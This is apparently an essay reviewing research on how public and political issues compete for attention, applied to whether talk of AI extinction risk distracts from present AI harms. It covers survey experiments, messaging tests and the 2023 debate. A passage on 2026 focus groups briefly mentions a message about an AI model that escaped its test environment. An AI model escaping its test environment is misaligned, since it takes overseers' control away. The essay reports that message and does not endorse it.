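The fifth stage suggests that losing the public's attention may harm efforts to deal with a problem less than it seems. The US government has tended to set up new organisations when public concern about a problem peaks or soon afterwards, and these can outlast the concern. The cycle doesn't always end in neglect, either. Downs expected interest in the environment to wane, and it has gone up and down since, but the long-term trend has been upward.

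In Hilgartner and Bosk's model, problems compete for attention in arenas that include newspapers, courts, legislatures and charities. Dramatic and novel problems do best. Because audiences tire of the same drama, the people promoting a problem must keep finding new ways to present it. Success in one arena also helps in others, as when a newspaper story prompts a hearing, which reporters then cover. A problem that drops out of the news may therefore lose attention elsewhere too.

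More attention in one medium can also lead to less in another. *Unveiling Climate Adaptation* (Roth, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tracked attention to climate adaptation (preparing for floods, heat and other effects of climate change) from 2012 to 2021. In the Netherlands, more attention on Twitter tended to lead to more news coverage, but in the United Kingdom, more news coverage tended to lead to less attention on Twitter.

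Hilgartner and Bosk thought that people's compassion was limited as well. In their view, people deal first with problems that affect them directly, and may have little "surplus compassion" left for other people's problems. This idea is close to the finite pool of worry, but they proposed it as part of a theory and did not test it.

### One major issue at a time

A government can work on hundreds of problems at once by dividing them among committees, departments and agencies, but its leaders can't divide their own attention like this. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Jones and Baumgartner argue that governments therefore take up major issues more or less one at a time. In *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress*, Lewallen (2024) uses the term "serial shift" for the move from handling many issues at once to focusing on one, and says that making a decision requires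 this shift. Each issue also has its own advocates and disputes, so the choice of issue partly determines whose arguments leaders hear.

This bottleneck may explain why most policies barely change from one year to the next while a few change dramatically, which is the pattern *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* (True, Jones and Baumgartner, 2006) addresses. Specialists in a committee or agency can make small adjustments on their own, but a major reform usually needs leaders to take an interest. If so, a problem that loses their attention will probably keep its staff and most of its budget, but it will lose the chance of a major reform, and another chance may not come for years.

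The rules for passing laws could also produce this pattern. When a law needs the agreement of two chambers and a president, policy would stay the same for long periods even if politicians could attend to every issue at once. But if limited attention is a cause, a crisis that takes up leaders' time should stall unrelated bills even when they have enough support to pass, which the rules alone wouldn't explain.

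### Zhu's zero-sum model

Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, turned the idea of limited room into an equation. Earlier researchers had often studied how news about one issue affected public concern about that issue alone. In a preliminary test, Zhu found that leaving out competing issues made the effect of news look between 30% and 78% larger. The new model was:

ΔP = b × Σ(M × Qᵢ) − c × Σ(Nᵢ × P)

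- ΔP is the change over a week in the percentage of people who name the main issue as the country's most important problem.
- M is the number of news stories about the main issue.
- Qᵢ is the percentage of people who name a competing issue, i.
- Nᵢ is the number of stories about that competing issue.
- P is the percentage of people who name the main issue.
- b and c show how strongly news moves people from one issue to another.

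All values on the right-hand side are from the previous week, and Σ is the sum over all the competing issues. The first term is recruitment, in which people who had named another issue switch to the main one because of news about it. The second is defection, in which people leave the main issue because of news about others.

For example, suppose 20% of people name the budget deficit and 30% name a war, each issue gets 10 stories, and b and c are both 0.005. The deficit gains 0.005 × 10 × 30 = 1.5 percentage points from the war and loses 0.005 × 10 × 20 = 1 point to it, so the deficit rises to 20.5% and the war falls to 29.5%. When coverage is equal, the smaller issue gains because more people can switch from the larger issue than from the smaller one.

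The war's loss in this example equals the deficit's gain because the model assumes a crowding-out rate of 1. The data can still show whether news about one issue draws people away from another. If it does, the recruitment coefficient should be positive. Zhu tested this on three issues in the United States between June 1990 and April 1991: the budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession. The news data were stories on the front page of *The New York Times* and on three networks' evening newscasts.

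| News about | People who had named | Recruitment coefficient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit | War | 0.53 | News took people from the other issue |
| War | Deficit | 0.47 | News took people from the other issue |
| Deficit | Recession | −0.10 | News sent people to the other issue |
| War | Recession | −0.11 | News sent people to the other issue |
| Recession | Deficit | 0.05 | Not significant |
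| Recession | War | About 0.2 | Not significant |

War news drew people's attention away from the budget deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and again as the American-led military build-up grew. Deficit news drew it back around the federal government shutdown in October.

The recession gained attention from news about both the war and the deficit. Zhu attributes this to reporters, who often speculated about damage to the economy when covering either one. The same thing seems to have happened in the pandemic, when attention to unemployment rose along with attention to the virus.

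Zhu concluded that competition was the norm, because four of the six coefficients were positive. But only two of those were statistically significant, as were both negative coefficients, so the results are much more mixed than the phrase "zero-sum" suggests. They also rest on only 16 polls. Zhu filled in the other weeks by drawing straight lines between polls, which produced 48 weekly figures but no new information, so the significance tests probably overstate how certain the results are.

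Zhu acknowledged that the test also assumed the three issues competed only with one another, although together they made up just 40% of people's answers. The polls asked for the most important problem, so they measured which issue people put first rather than how much they worried about each one.

### Which issues lose their place

In *Killer and Victim Issues*, Brosius and Kepplinger (1995) compared two models of which issues lose coverage when another gains it. In their equal-displacement model, when one issue gains 10 stories, the others lose 10 between them, so each loses a little. In their restructuring model, a surprising event creates a "killer issue" that pushes several others off the agenda completely but does not affect the rest.

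They tested both models on the news programmes of Germany's two main television stations in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl nuclear accident, and on 53 weekly surveys about 16 issues. They found no killer issues in the news but several in public concern. When television covered these issues more, people became more concerned about them and less concerned about others.

The killer issues may have appeared in the public's answers and not in the news because a newsroom, though its space is limited, can make room for a new issue without dropping an old one entirely. With a dozen slots a night, it can cut one story each from several subjects over a week. According to Zhu, people who can name as many important issues as they like give no more than four or five on average, so a new one may push an old one off the list altogether. People would again be changing their priorities, without necessarily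 worrying less about the old issue.

The journalism researcher Monika Djerf-Pierre studied 30 years of Swedish television news and found that environmental stories lost airtime to stories about the economy and war, particularly in times of crisis.

Djerf-Pierre also studied competition among environmental problems, using every environmental story on Sweden's main public-service news programme from 1961 to 2010. When coverage of one problem surged, coverage of the others tended to rise too, so the problems did not crowd one another out. Something else, such as an election campaign about the environment, could have raised coverage of them all, but this would have been hard if environmental coverage had a strict limit.

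Lost coverage may not come back when the crisis ends. The University of Gothenburg's *Spirals of Attention*, which describes a research project on Swedish environmental journalism, says that the environment topped the agenda for parties, voters and the media in the 1988 election. Interest began to decline a few years later, when Sweden was in a deep recession. Swedish newsrooms also made large cuts to their environmental reporting, and an editor with no environment reporter will probably run fewer environmental stories even when the economy recovers.

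### Disaster relief during the Olympics

In May 1999, a storm in India killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The American networks covered the shooting at length and ignored the storm, and the storm's victims got no relief from the US government. About a year earlier, a very similar storm had struck India when there was less competing news. The networks covered it, and two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which made US relief available.

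Two storms can't show that coverage made the difference, and neither can a simple correlation between coverage and relief. The worst disasters tend to get more of both, and officials may tell reporters about disasters they already plan to help with. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) used the Olympic Games because they affect whether a disaster gets into the news but are unrelated to how much help its victims need. An earthquake during the Games is just as deadly, but it has to compete with them for airtime.

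Their second measure was "news pressure", the number of minutes a typical evening newscast gave to its top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster. Big news raises this number. On the day in 1995 when a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder, the top three stories took an average of 16.5 minutes, the highest figure that year.

Eisensee and Strömberg applied both measures to 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. They compared disasters of the same type, in the same country and the same season, and found these differences:

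| | All disasters | Top three stories 2.4 minutes longer | During the Olympics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of network news coverage | About 10% | Down 4 percentage points | Down about 5 points |
| Chance of US relief | About 20% | Down 3 points | Down about 6 points |

A disaster during the Olympics was about half as likely as usual to make the news and nearly a third less likely to get American relief. In the sample, 448 disasters overlapped with the Games or happened just before them. If the average effect applied to all of them, about 27 got no relief because of their timing. According to *The Olympics Make You Care Less About Milwaukee*, a blog post about the research, a disaster at the busiest time for news needed six times as many casualties as one at the quietest time to have the same chance of relief.

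Dividing the loss of relief by the loss of coverage gives an estimate of the effect of coverage itself. For news pressure, this is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75, so a news story raises the chance of relief by about 75 percentage points. Eisensee and Strömberg's estimate, which uses both measures and adjusts for the numbers killed and affected, was 68 points. It is imprecise, and the true figure could be as low as about 20.

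The estimate also applies only to borderline disasters, which the networks would cover in a quiet week and skip in a busy one. An enormous earthquake would get relief and a small landslide would not, whether or not the networks covered them. Averaged over all disasters, coverage probably raises the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points.

The same division for the Olympics gives 6 ÷ 5, which would mean that coverage raises the chance of relief by more than 100 percentage points. This impossible result may be due to chance, or the Games may reduce relief in some way other than through the news, for example by distracting the officials who decide.

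Eisensee and Strömberg tested whether distracted officials could explain their results. When they dropped the Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984, which had created political problems for officials, the link between the Olympics and relief was just as strong. They also dropped the busiest third of each year's news, reasoning that an official is unlikely to declare a disaster just because little is on television, and the effects were as large or larger. These tests don't completely rule out distraction, but they make the news the most likely explanation.

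The study shows that losing news coverage can change what a government does. It is weaker evidence that dangers compete with each other for coverage, because it shows the Olympics displacing an earthquake. A new danger might displace sport from the news without reducing coverage of other dangers.

Limited space is only one reason a disaster gets little coverage. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a drought has to kill 40,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of making the news. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar imbalance in 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. Foreign earthquakes, accidents and wildfires got far more attention than floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. A drought is slow and hard to film, so it might go unreported even when there is little other news.

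News coverage may also influence how governments divide their money. Jakobsen (2000), in *Focus on the CNN Effect Misses the Point*, argues that in the 1990s funds moved from preventing wars and rebuilding afterwards, and other cheaper long-term work, to emergency relief because the media mostly covered the fighting. If so, the coverage would have shifted money between responses to the same danger.

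### Attacks on busy news days

If big stories crowd out others, a government that expects bad publicity has a reason to act when something else will dominate the news. In *Attack When the World Is Not Watching*, Durante and Zhuravskaya (2015) tested whether either side in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict timed its attacks this way between 2000 and 2011. They compared the dates of attacks with the length of the top three unrelated stories on American television, and with major political and sporting events scheduled in advance.

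Zhuravskaya (2017), in *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines*, reports that Israeli forces carried out attacks on 53.2% of the days just before such events and on 38.7% of other days. There were about 1.5 times as many victims per day on those days as on other days. Palestinian attacks showed no such pattern. Durante and Zhuravskaya had been unsure what to expect from Palestinian groups, because publicity could hurt them in the United States but help them recruit elsewhere.

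A gap like this could be a coincidence, so the more persuasive evidence is that the pattern disappears where deliberate timing would be impossible or pointless. Israeli attacks did not become more common before natural disasters, which also fill the news but are unpredictable. The timing of targeted killings, which the army carries out whenever it can reach the target, was unrelated to the news. The pattern also appeared only for attacks with heavy weapons, which are more likely to kill civilians and so to attract criticism. It is hard to think of an explanation other than deliberate timing that fits all of these results.

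The attacks came a day before the big events because of how television covered attacks. Reports on the day of an attack and on the day after were equally likely to give the number of victims, but next-day reports more often showed funerals and interviews with relatives. The big events therefore displaced the coverage most likely to upset viewers.

Officials can use the news coverage of one danger to hide unwelcome news about something else. On the afternoon of September 11, 2001, Jo Moore, an adviser in the British government, sent a memo calling that day "a very good day to get out anything we want to bury". The memo leaked, and news outlets reported on her plan.

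### Agendas that grow

Even a newscast can expand. On that same day, the American networks abandoned their half-hour format, and the top three stories ran for 90 minutes. The change was so exceptional that Eisensee and Strömberg left the day out of their data.

The space for news has also grown permanently, first with 24-hour channels and then with websites and social media. Zhu thought in 1992 that such growth would add material without increasing the number of issues people could follow. That is plausible, but the limit would then be the audience's attention rather than the space in the news, and a website can keep publishing stories about a minor danger for the few people who want them.

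A single story can also cover several dangers. *Climate Change in American Media* (Broad, 2024) analysed 1.1 million stories from the front page of *The New York Times* and from news organisations' Twitter accounts. The usual method, which counts any story containing certain keywords, overstated attention to climate change by two to three times, because many of the stories it counted were mainly about something else, such as farming, health or the economy.

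Measuring crowding out requires deciding what counts as coverage of a danger. A story about a failed harvest that mentions climate change takes no space from other climate stories, and it may reach readers who would have skipped a story mainly about climate. Counting only main topics misses this kind of attention, while counting keywords treats a passing mention as equal to a full report. Broad found that climate change was becoming part of stories on a growing range of subjects, but only in prestigious and specialist publications, not in newer media.

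Coverage of one danger can increase coverage of a similar one. Eisensee and Strömberg found that the networks were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days, the opposite of what "disaster fatigue" would predict. Zhu cites research on AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases in which coverage of one either had no effect on coverage of the others or increased it. On Bluesky in 2026, attention to Israel and Palestine likewise grew when the conflict with Iran broke out.

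Zhu later stopped taking the zero-sum principle for granted. In *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (2022), a study of American public opinion from 1958 to 2020, Peng and Zhu wrote that it was unsettled whether issues mainly compete or cooperate.

Related topics can still compete for attention, however. After the ferry *Sewol* sank off South Korea in 2014, people blamed both the government and the ferry's owner. On news sites, blogs and Twitter, more attention to the owner meant less attention to the government. The two were competing answers to the question of who was responsible.

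## Survey experiments on AI risk

The distraction hypothesis holds that attention to existential risk from AI reduces concern about AI's present harms. It assumes that the dangers of AI compete for attention. Human extinction and biased hiring software are very different dangers, but they are related because both come from AI. Related subjects can compete for attention, as the owner of the *Sewol* and the South Korean government did, or gain it together, as COVID-19 and unemployment did.

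Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

### Five headlines and three questions

In each experiment, three groups read five headlines about AI and the opening lines of the stories. One group read only about catastrophic risks, another only about immediate harms, and the third only about benefits. A control group read no headlines. To keep the style the same, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated statements about what AI might do, including catastrophes and immediate harms.

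The questions changed between experiments. Study 1 asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi called this measure "capability", but later suspected that respondents had mixed up how likely a problem was with how serious it would be. The wording also leaves it unclear what someone should answer if they think AI could wipe out humanity but almost certainly won't.

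Participants in Study 2 therefore answered separate questions about how likely each outcome was within the next ten years ("likelihood") and how significant it would be if it happened ("impact"). The first two studies raised doubts about how differently people understood the three measures, so Study 3 used all three.

| Study | Date in 2024 | People | Ratings of AI's risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 1 | 3,000 in the United States | Capability (1 to 5) |
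| 2 | May 21 | 1,500 in the United States, 1,500 in the United Kingdom | Likelihood and impact (1 to 10) |
| 3 | June 13 | 4,800 in the United States | Capability (1 to 5 and 1 to 10), likelihood and impact (1 to 10) |

In Studies 1 and 2, each person rated one randomly chosen statement about catastrophic risks and one about immediate harms. In Study 3, people rated all the statements of both kinds, so a single oddly worded statement had less effect on the measure.

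### What the headlines changed

Headlines about catastrophe made people more likely to believe that AI could cause one. On the five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to do so rose by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. On the ten-point scale in Study 3, ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

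Under the distraction hypothesis, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. Six of the seven estimates that Hoes and Gilardi report are increases. The intervals in this table are approximate because they are calculated from rounded p-values.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change after catastrophe headlines | p-value | Adjusted p-value | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
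| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 | Below 0.005 | +0.05 to +0.31 at the widest |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 | +0.02 to +0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 | −0.11 to +0.39 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 | +0.03 to +0.69 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 | −0.18 to +0.32 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | Below 0.005 | 0.051 | −0.71 to −0.13 at the widest |
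| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 | −0.18 to +0.40 |

On the five-point capability scale, ratings for immediate harms rose about half as much as those for catastrophic risks, so the crowding-out rate was roughly −0.6 in Study 1 and −0.5 in Study 3. This looks like affect generalisation, but a simpler explanation is that people inferred from headlines about AI escaping human control that AI is powerful enough to replace workers and produce convincing fakes too. They could have drawn that inference without becoming more afraid.

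The adjusted p-values matter because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. If none were true, about three or four would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. After the adjustment, only the increase in Study 1 remains significant, so the evidence that worry about catastrophe increases worry about immediate harms is weak.

But the adjustment also makes a real distraction effect easier to miss. The fall in impact in Study 2 had an adjusted p-value of 0.051. That is just above the 0.05 threshold, but it is practically the same evidence as 0.049. Without Study 3, this would have been a reason to take the distraction hypothesis seriously.

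### How large a fall the results allow

Study 3 did not find the fall again, but it could have missed a small one. A p-value of 0.45 means that the estimate of +0.11 was about 0.755 standard errors from zero. The standard error was therefore 0.11 ÷ 0.755, or about 0.146, and the 95% confidence interval is:

0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146 = −0.18 to +0.40

This excludes a fall anywhere near the 0.42 points of Study 2. It does not exclude a fall of 0.1 points.

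The interval is surprisingly wide for a study of 4,800 people. If the four groups were equal in size, answers would have to be more spread out than numbers picked at random from 1 to 10 to produce a standard error of 0.146. Probably only some of the participants answered each question. If so, the total of 10,800 makes the tests sound more precise than they were.

Weighting the two estimates of impact by their precision gives an average fall of about 0.15 points, with an interval from −0.35 to +0.06. This assumes a standard error of 0.15 for Study 2, the largest consistent with its rounded p-value. If the actual standard error is smaller, the average fall would be larger and might be statistically significant.

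However, the two estimates differ by 0.53 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. A difference between the studies may therefore have affected the results, which makes the average harder to interpret. Only Study 2 had British participants, and its participants each rated a single immediate harm. The fall in Study 2 was also nearly 5% of the scale's range, about twice as large as the declines in climate concern in the two British panels after months of the pandemic. That is a large effect for reading five headlines, so chance probably exaggerated it.

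Combining the two likelihood estimates in the same way gives a rise of about 0.18 points, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.38. So catastrophe headlines may have made immediate harms seem slightly less serious but slightly more likely. Job loss may look less serious next to extinction, just as borderline dots looked less blue when Levari and colleagues showed people more blue ones. Stories about powerful AI may also make every effect of AI seem more likely. If concern depends on likelihood multiplied by impact, the two changes would roughly cancel out.

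### What the ratings leave out

The three questions covered capability, likelihood and impact, but not how worried people were. The answers are judgements about risk, like the estimates of deaths that Tversky and Johnson collected.

The impact ratings may also miss small changes in how serious people think a harm is. People rated the impact of catastrophic risks about the same as that of immediate harms. This is probably because the scale stops at 10, which leaves little room above the rating of 8 for misinformation, rather than because people think human extinction is no more significant than biased decisions.

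Some of the 19 outcomes that Hoes and Gilardi measured across the studies came closer to measuring priorities. These included rankings of AI's risks, signing a petition for responsible AI development, and the importance of other societal issues. The last of these bears on whether fear of AI displaces concern about dangers such as climate change, but the article gives results only for capability, likelihood and impact.

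The comparison with a control group also measures only the effect of reading about catastrophe instead of nothing, whereas a newspaper editor with limited space may run a story about extinction instead of one about biased hiring software. Readers might then never learn of a new case, even if they keep all the concern they already had about hiring software. To measure that loss, we would compare people who read the catastrophe headlines with people who read the immediate-harm headlines.

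Hoes and Gilardi state their conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. They write in their title that existential risk narratives "do not distract", but in their results section they report only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, and Gilardi says that public discourse "shouldn't be 'either-or'". The more cautious statements fit the data better. They also leave open whether talk of extinction takes up legislators' time or research money, which a survey of individual readers could not settle.

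### Longer texts and a public talk

Five headlines are a weak treatment, and even a text about jobs may not change how people feel about their jobs. UC Merced describes a March 2024 experiment in which researchers told people that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those who heard it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who heard it was decades away. Anil Menon, one of the researchers, called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". If a text about automation hardly changes such beliefs, we should not expect a few headlines about extinction to change them much, whether or not people have a finite pool of worry.

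The closest thing to a replication used a longer text. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions. To check that reading could change opinions at all, they gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major societal harms.

Afterwards, these readers thought AI's effect on society was worse and had less confidence that safety testing could prevent harm. Their answers about whether AI would replace human workers barely moved, and the data were about seven times as likely if the text had no effect on those answers as if it had one. Fear of catastrophe therefore made job replacement seem neither more nor less likely. However, the questions were mostly about whether AI would match doctors and teachers and whether people would prefer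 it, so a reader could have become more or less worried about jobs without changing any answer.

Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers before and after the reading, but did not compare them with the answers of participants who had read neutral texts. The questions about safety testing also changed after the reading, which may explain some of the drop in confidence. The shift in views of AI's overall effect on society is more convincing, because the evidence for it was extremely strong.

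Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied an even stronger treatment. They surveyed 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard, where Nate Soares argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone and Greg Kestin presented counterarguments. Respondents' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies were largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, it rose by 12 percentage points.

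The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. But the statement put AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, so people could agree without giving either one lower priority. Kestin and Soares did not ask about immediate harms. The audience had also chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and people who have just heard a speaker may feel pressure to agree. Organisers of a similar event could test the distraction hypothesis by also asking about bias and job loss and surveying a similar audience at an unrelated talk.

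### Worries about AI as complements

Some people who fear extinction from AI think that worries about AI are complements, like printers and ink, so that more of one leads to more of the other. They argue that learning about a new danger from a technology rarely makes its other dangers seem smaller, and usually makes the technology seem less trustworthy in general. They add that many remedies help with both kinds of danger, or help with one without making the other worse.

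The results for capability and the more negative view of AI among Hou and colleagues' readers both fit this argument. Surveys also find that people who worry about one AI problem tend to worry about others. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 survey by the website Clearer Thinking, in which 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI from 0 to 4. All 120 pairs of concerns were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48. People who were more concerned about superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans in every domain) also tended to be more concerned about discrimination, scams and job loss.

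Travis M. also reports that a single factor, a kind of general concern about AI, accounted for about 50% of the variation in answers. This adds little to what the correlations already show, since 16 ratings with an average correlation of 0.48 will almost inevitably produce a factor of about that size. It also doesn't conflict with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that existential and immediate risks form separate factors, because separate factors can still be correlated, just as children who are good at reading tend to be good at arithmetic.

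These correlations are weak evidence that one worry causes another, because some people worry more in general and some give high ratings to whatever a survey asks about.

Clearer Thinking also ran a small experiment in which about half the participants read a one-sentence definition of each problem and the rest read a longer description with examples. Average concern was 0.14 points higher with the longer descriptions, but the difference was not statistically significant. We would expect this result if people had a fixed pool of worry, because frightening details about all 16 problems could not raise the total. But we would also expect it if the details did not frighten anyone. With about 200 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.28 standard deviations or more.

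Superintelligence ranked 13th of the 16 concerns, and misinformation, scams and authoritarian control were the top three. Superintelligence still averaged more than 2, or "somewhat concerned", as did every other concern except the suffering of AI systems. Most of the concerns below the top three had such similar averages that their order could easily change in another survey.

The argument that AI worries are complements has at least three limits. First, a grant for research on controlling superintelligent AI can't also pay for an audit of hiring software. Second, remedies can conflict. Putting advanced AI under the control of a few organisations might make an accident easier to prevent, but it would increase the danger that those organisations gain too much power. Third, a person who becomes deeply committed to fighting one danger may come to see the other as a rival cause, and experiments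 on ordinary readers would not detect this.

Headlines about extinction don't reduce concern about immediate harms, but headlines about immediate harms might still reduce concern about extinction. Someone who thinks that biased decisions are the real problem with AI might support a fix for bias and conclude that AI is otherwise safe.

### Messages that move people to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would make 1,063 Americans most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages.

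Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, then weapons of mass destruction, then inequality and mental health. Messages about existential risk scored lowest. They ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Like a ranking question, this method only compares messages with each other. A message scores well when people pick it as the best of four more often than as the worst. Even if all 18 messages would have persuaded someone to sign a petition, some would still have received low scores. The test shows that jobs and children are better campaign subjects than extinction, but not that messages about extinction fail to persuade people, or that they make people less willing to act on jobs.

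A British trial suggests the same. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that in March 2026, Social Change Lab measured how willing 3,467 adults were to act after reading about various harms from AI. Extinction motivated people least, scoring 14 out of 100.

These results suggest a different way talk of extinction could do harm. A campaign has a limited number of speeches, advertisements and meetings with legislators. If it uses them for the message that persuades the fewest people, it may get less action of any kind on AI, even if nobody who hears the message becomes less concerned about jobs.

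Trippenbach and colleagues want to prevent both catastrophe and everyday harms, and they recommend starting with the everyday harms. They argue that public anger over a specific harm can lead to general rules. For example, a law passed in response to suicides linked to chatbots might require safety testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They acknowledge that politicians might stop at parental controls or warning labels.

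Their search data weakly suggest that attention can spread from immediate harms to extinction. Web searches for "AI extinction" rose slightly in August 2025, during a much larger surge in searches for "AI suicide" after news coverage of a 16-year-old's death. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. The distraction hypothesis concerns the opposite direction, from extinction to immediate harms, and this evidence comes from a single episode in data that fluctuate a lot.

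Some campaigners may not need to choose between current harms and future catastrophes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservatives and liberals reacted to messages as they heard them. Both groups liked a message that began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to an AI model that escaped its test environment, and ended with future catastrophes. But focus groups are small, and a fair test would also need to compare this message with a version that left out the catastrophes.

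## What the public record of the AI debate shows

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction changes what readers think about AI's immediate harms. Most people who have called such talk a distraction were at least as worried about where legislators, regulators and funders put their time and money, which a survey can't measure.

### From story crisis to open letters

The complaint that talk of superintelligence distracts from other AI issues is older than ChatGPT. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020 about the stories people tell about AI. The academics disagreed about how likely superintelligence was, but agreed that the topic drew attention away from others, including AI's possible benefits. One thought that stories of AI catastrophe are popular because they are vivid and easy to tell, which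 doesn't make catastrophe the greatest risk. The interviewers asked which stories were dominant and which were missing, so they probably invited this kind of answer. They pointed out that they had studied experts' beliefs about the stories rather than the stories themselves.

The charge that attention to existential risk crowds out concern about present harms became common in 2023. In late March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and two colleagues, known for a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter* (2023). They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, such as the exploitation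 of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. They agreed with some of its proposals, including watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these.

A one-sentence statement published on May 30 said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. More than 350 people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Goudarzi, 2023). Critics responded within days. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google researcher, told a Berlin conference that there was no evidence AI was close to "malevolent superintelligence". *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (Meyer, 2023) describes her as suspecting an attempt to divert attention from bias, disinformation and surveillance. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, said that the "sci-fi narrative"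 distracted people from "tractable areas that we could start working on today". In October, Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, said that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

Raji's complaint is mainly about attention and Buolamwini's is about priority. Neither requires anyone to become less worried about bias.

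### The case about regulators, money and companies

The law professor Ryan Calo made one of the strongest versions of the argument in a 2023 essay for Undark. He thought most of the signatories were sincere, but saw two ways their companies would gain from a public preoccupation with extinction. First, responding to it would cost them little. Reducing bias, job loss and energy use takes staff and money, whereas Calo expected "action" on extinction to consist of white papers, workshops and donations to computer science laboratories. Second, a technology powerful enough to end humanity sounds worth buying, and sounds like something a country must build before its rivals do.

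Calo answered the objection that people can deal with both kinds of danger by saying that they can in theory, but that money and attention are finite in practice. The signatories had themselves used the word "priority". His point about finite attention fits Hilgartner and Bosk's model of public arenas.

The *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* also argued that the focus on extinction let a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate while others were left out. If officials learn about AI mostly from the people who build it, their rules may neglect harms that the builders don't experience. Whittaker likewise told Context that the industry risked having too much influence over attempts to regulate it.

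So if the argument is right, talk of extinction would lead to weaker rules on present harms, less money for people working on them, and fewer invitations for those people to advise governments. All three could happen even if public concern about bias stayed the same or grew.

The claim about corporate interests is harder to defend, because companies disagree about which story suits them. Mollman (2023), in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction 'absurd…'*, reports that Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, also called the extinction debate a distraction. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned that speculative predictions could crowd out "proximate challenges". The investor Marc Andreessen dismissed both sets of worries and wanted companies to build AI as fast as possible. Some firms might gain from talk of extinction and others from ridiculing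 it. The critics' point about cost still holds, since a company can prefer whichever danger would be cheaper for it to address.

Some evidence suggests that the loudest voices were unrepresentative. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, which asked for the one thing that most worried them. Only 3% gave an answer about existential risk, which the paper contrasts with the topic's prominence in media and policy. But respondents had to choose one worry, and their answers were so varied that no category got more than 11%. Bias got 4.5%, and another 4% mentioned alignment and control. The survey therefore gives almost as little support for putting bias first as for putting existential risk first.

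### Grunewald's test

In late 2023 Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about existential risk, noticed that people on both sides were asserting their view without checking it. Grunewald looked at evidence from new policies, web searches, Twitter followers, grants, and the history of environmentalism.

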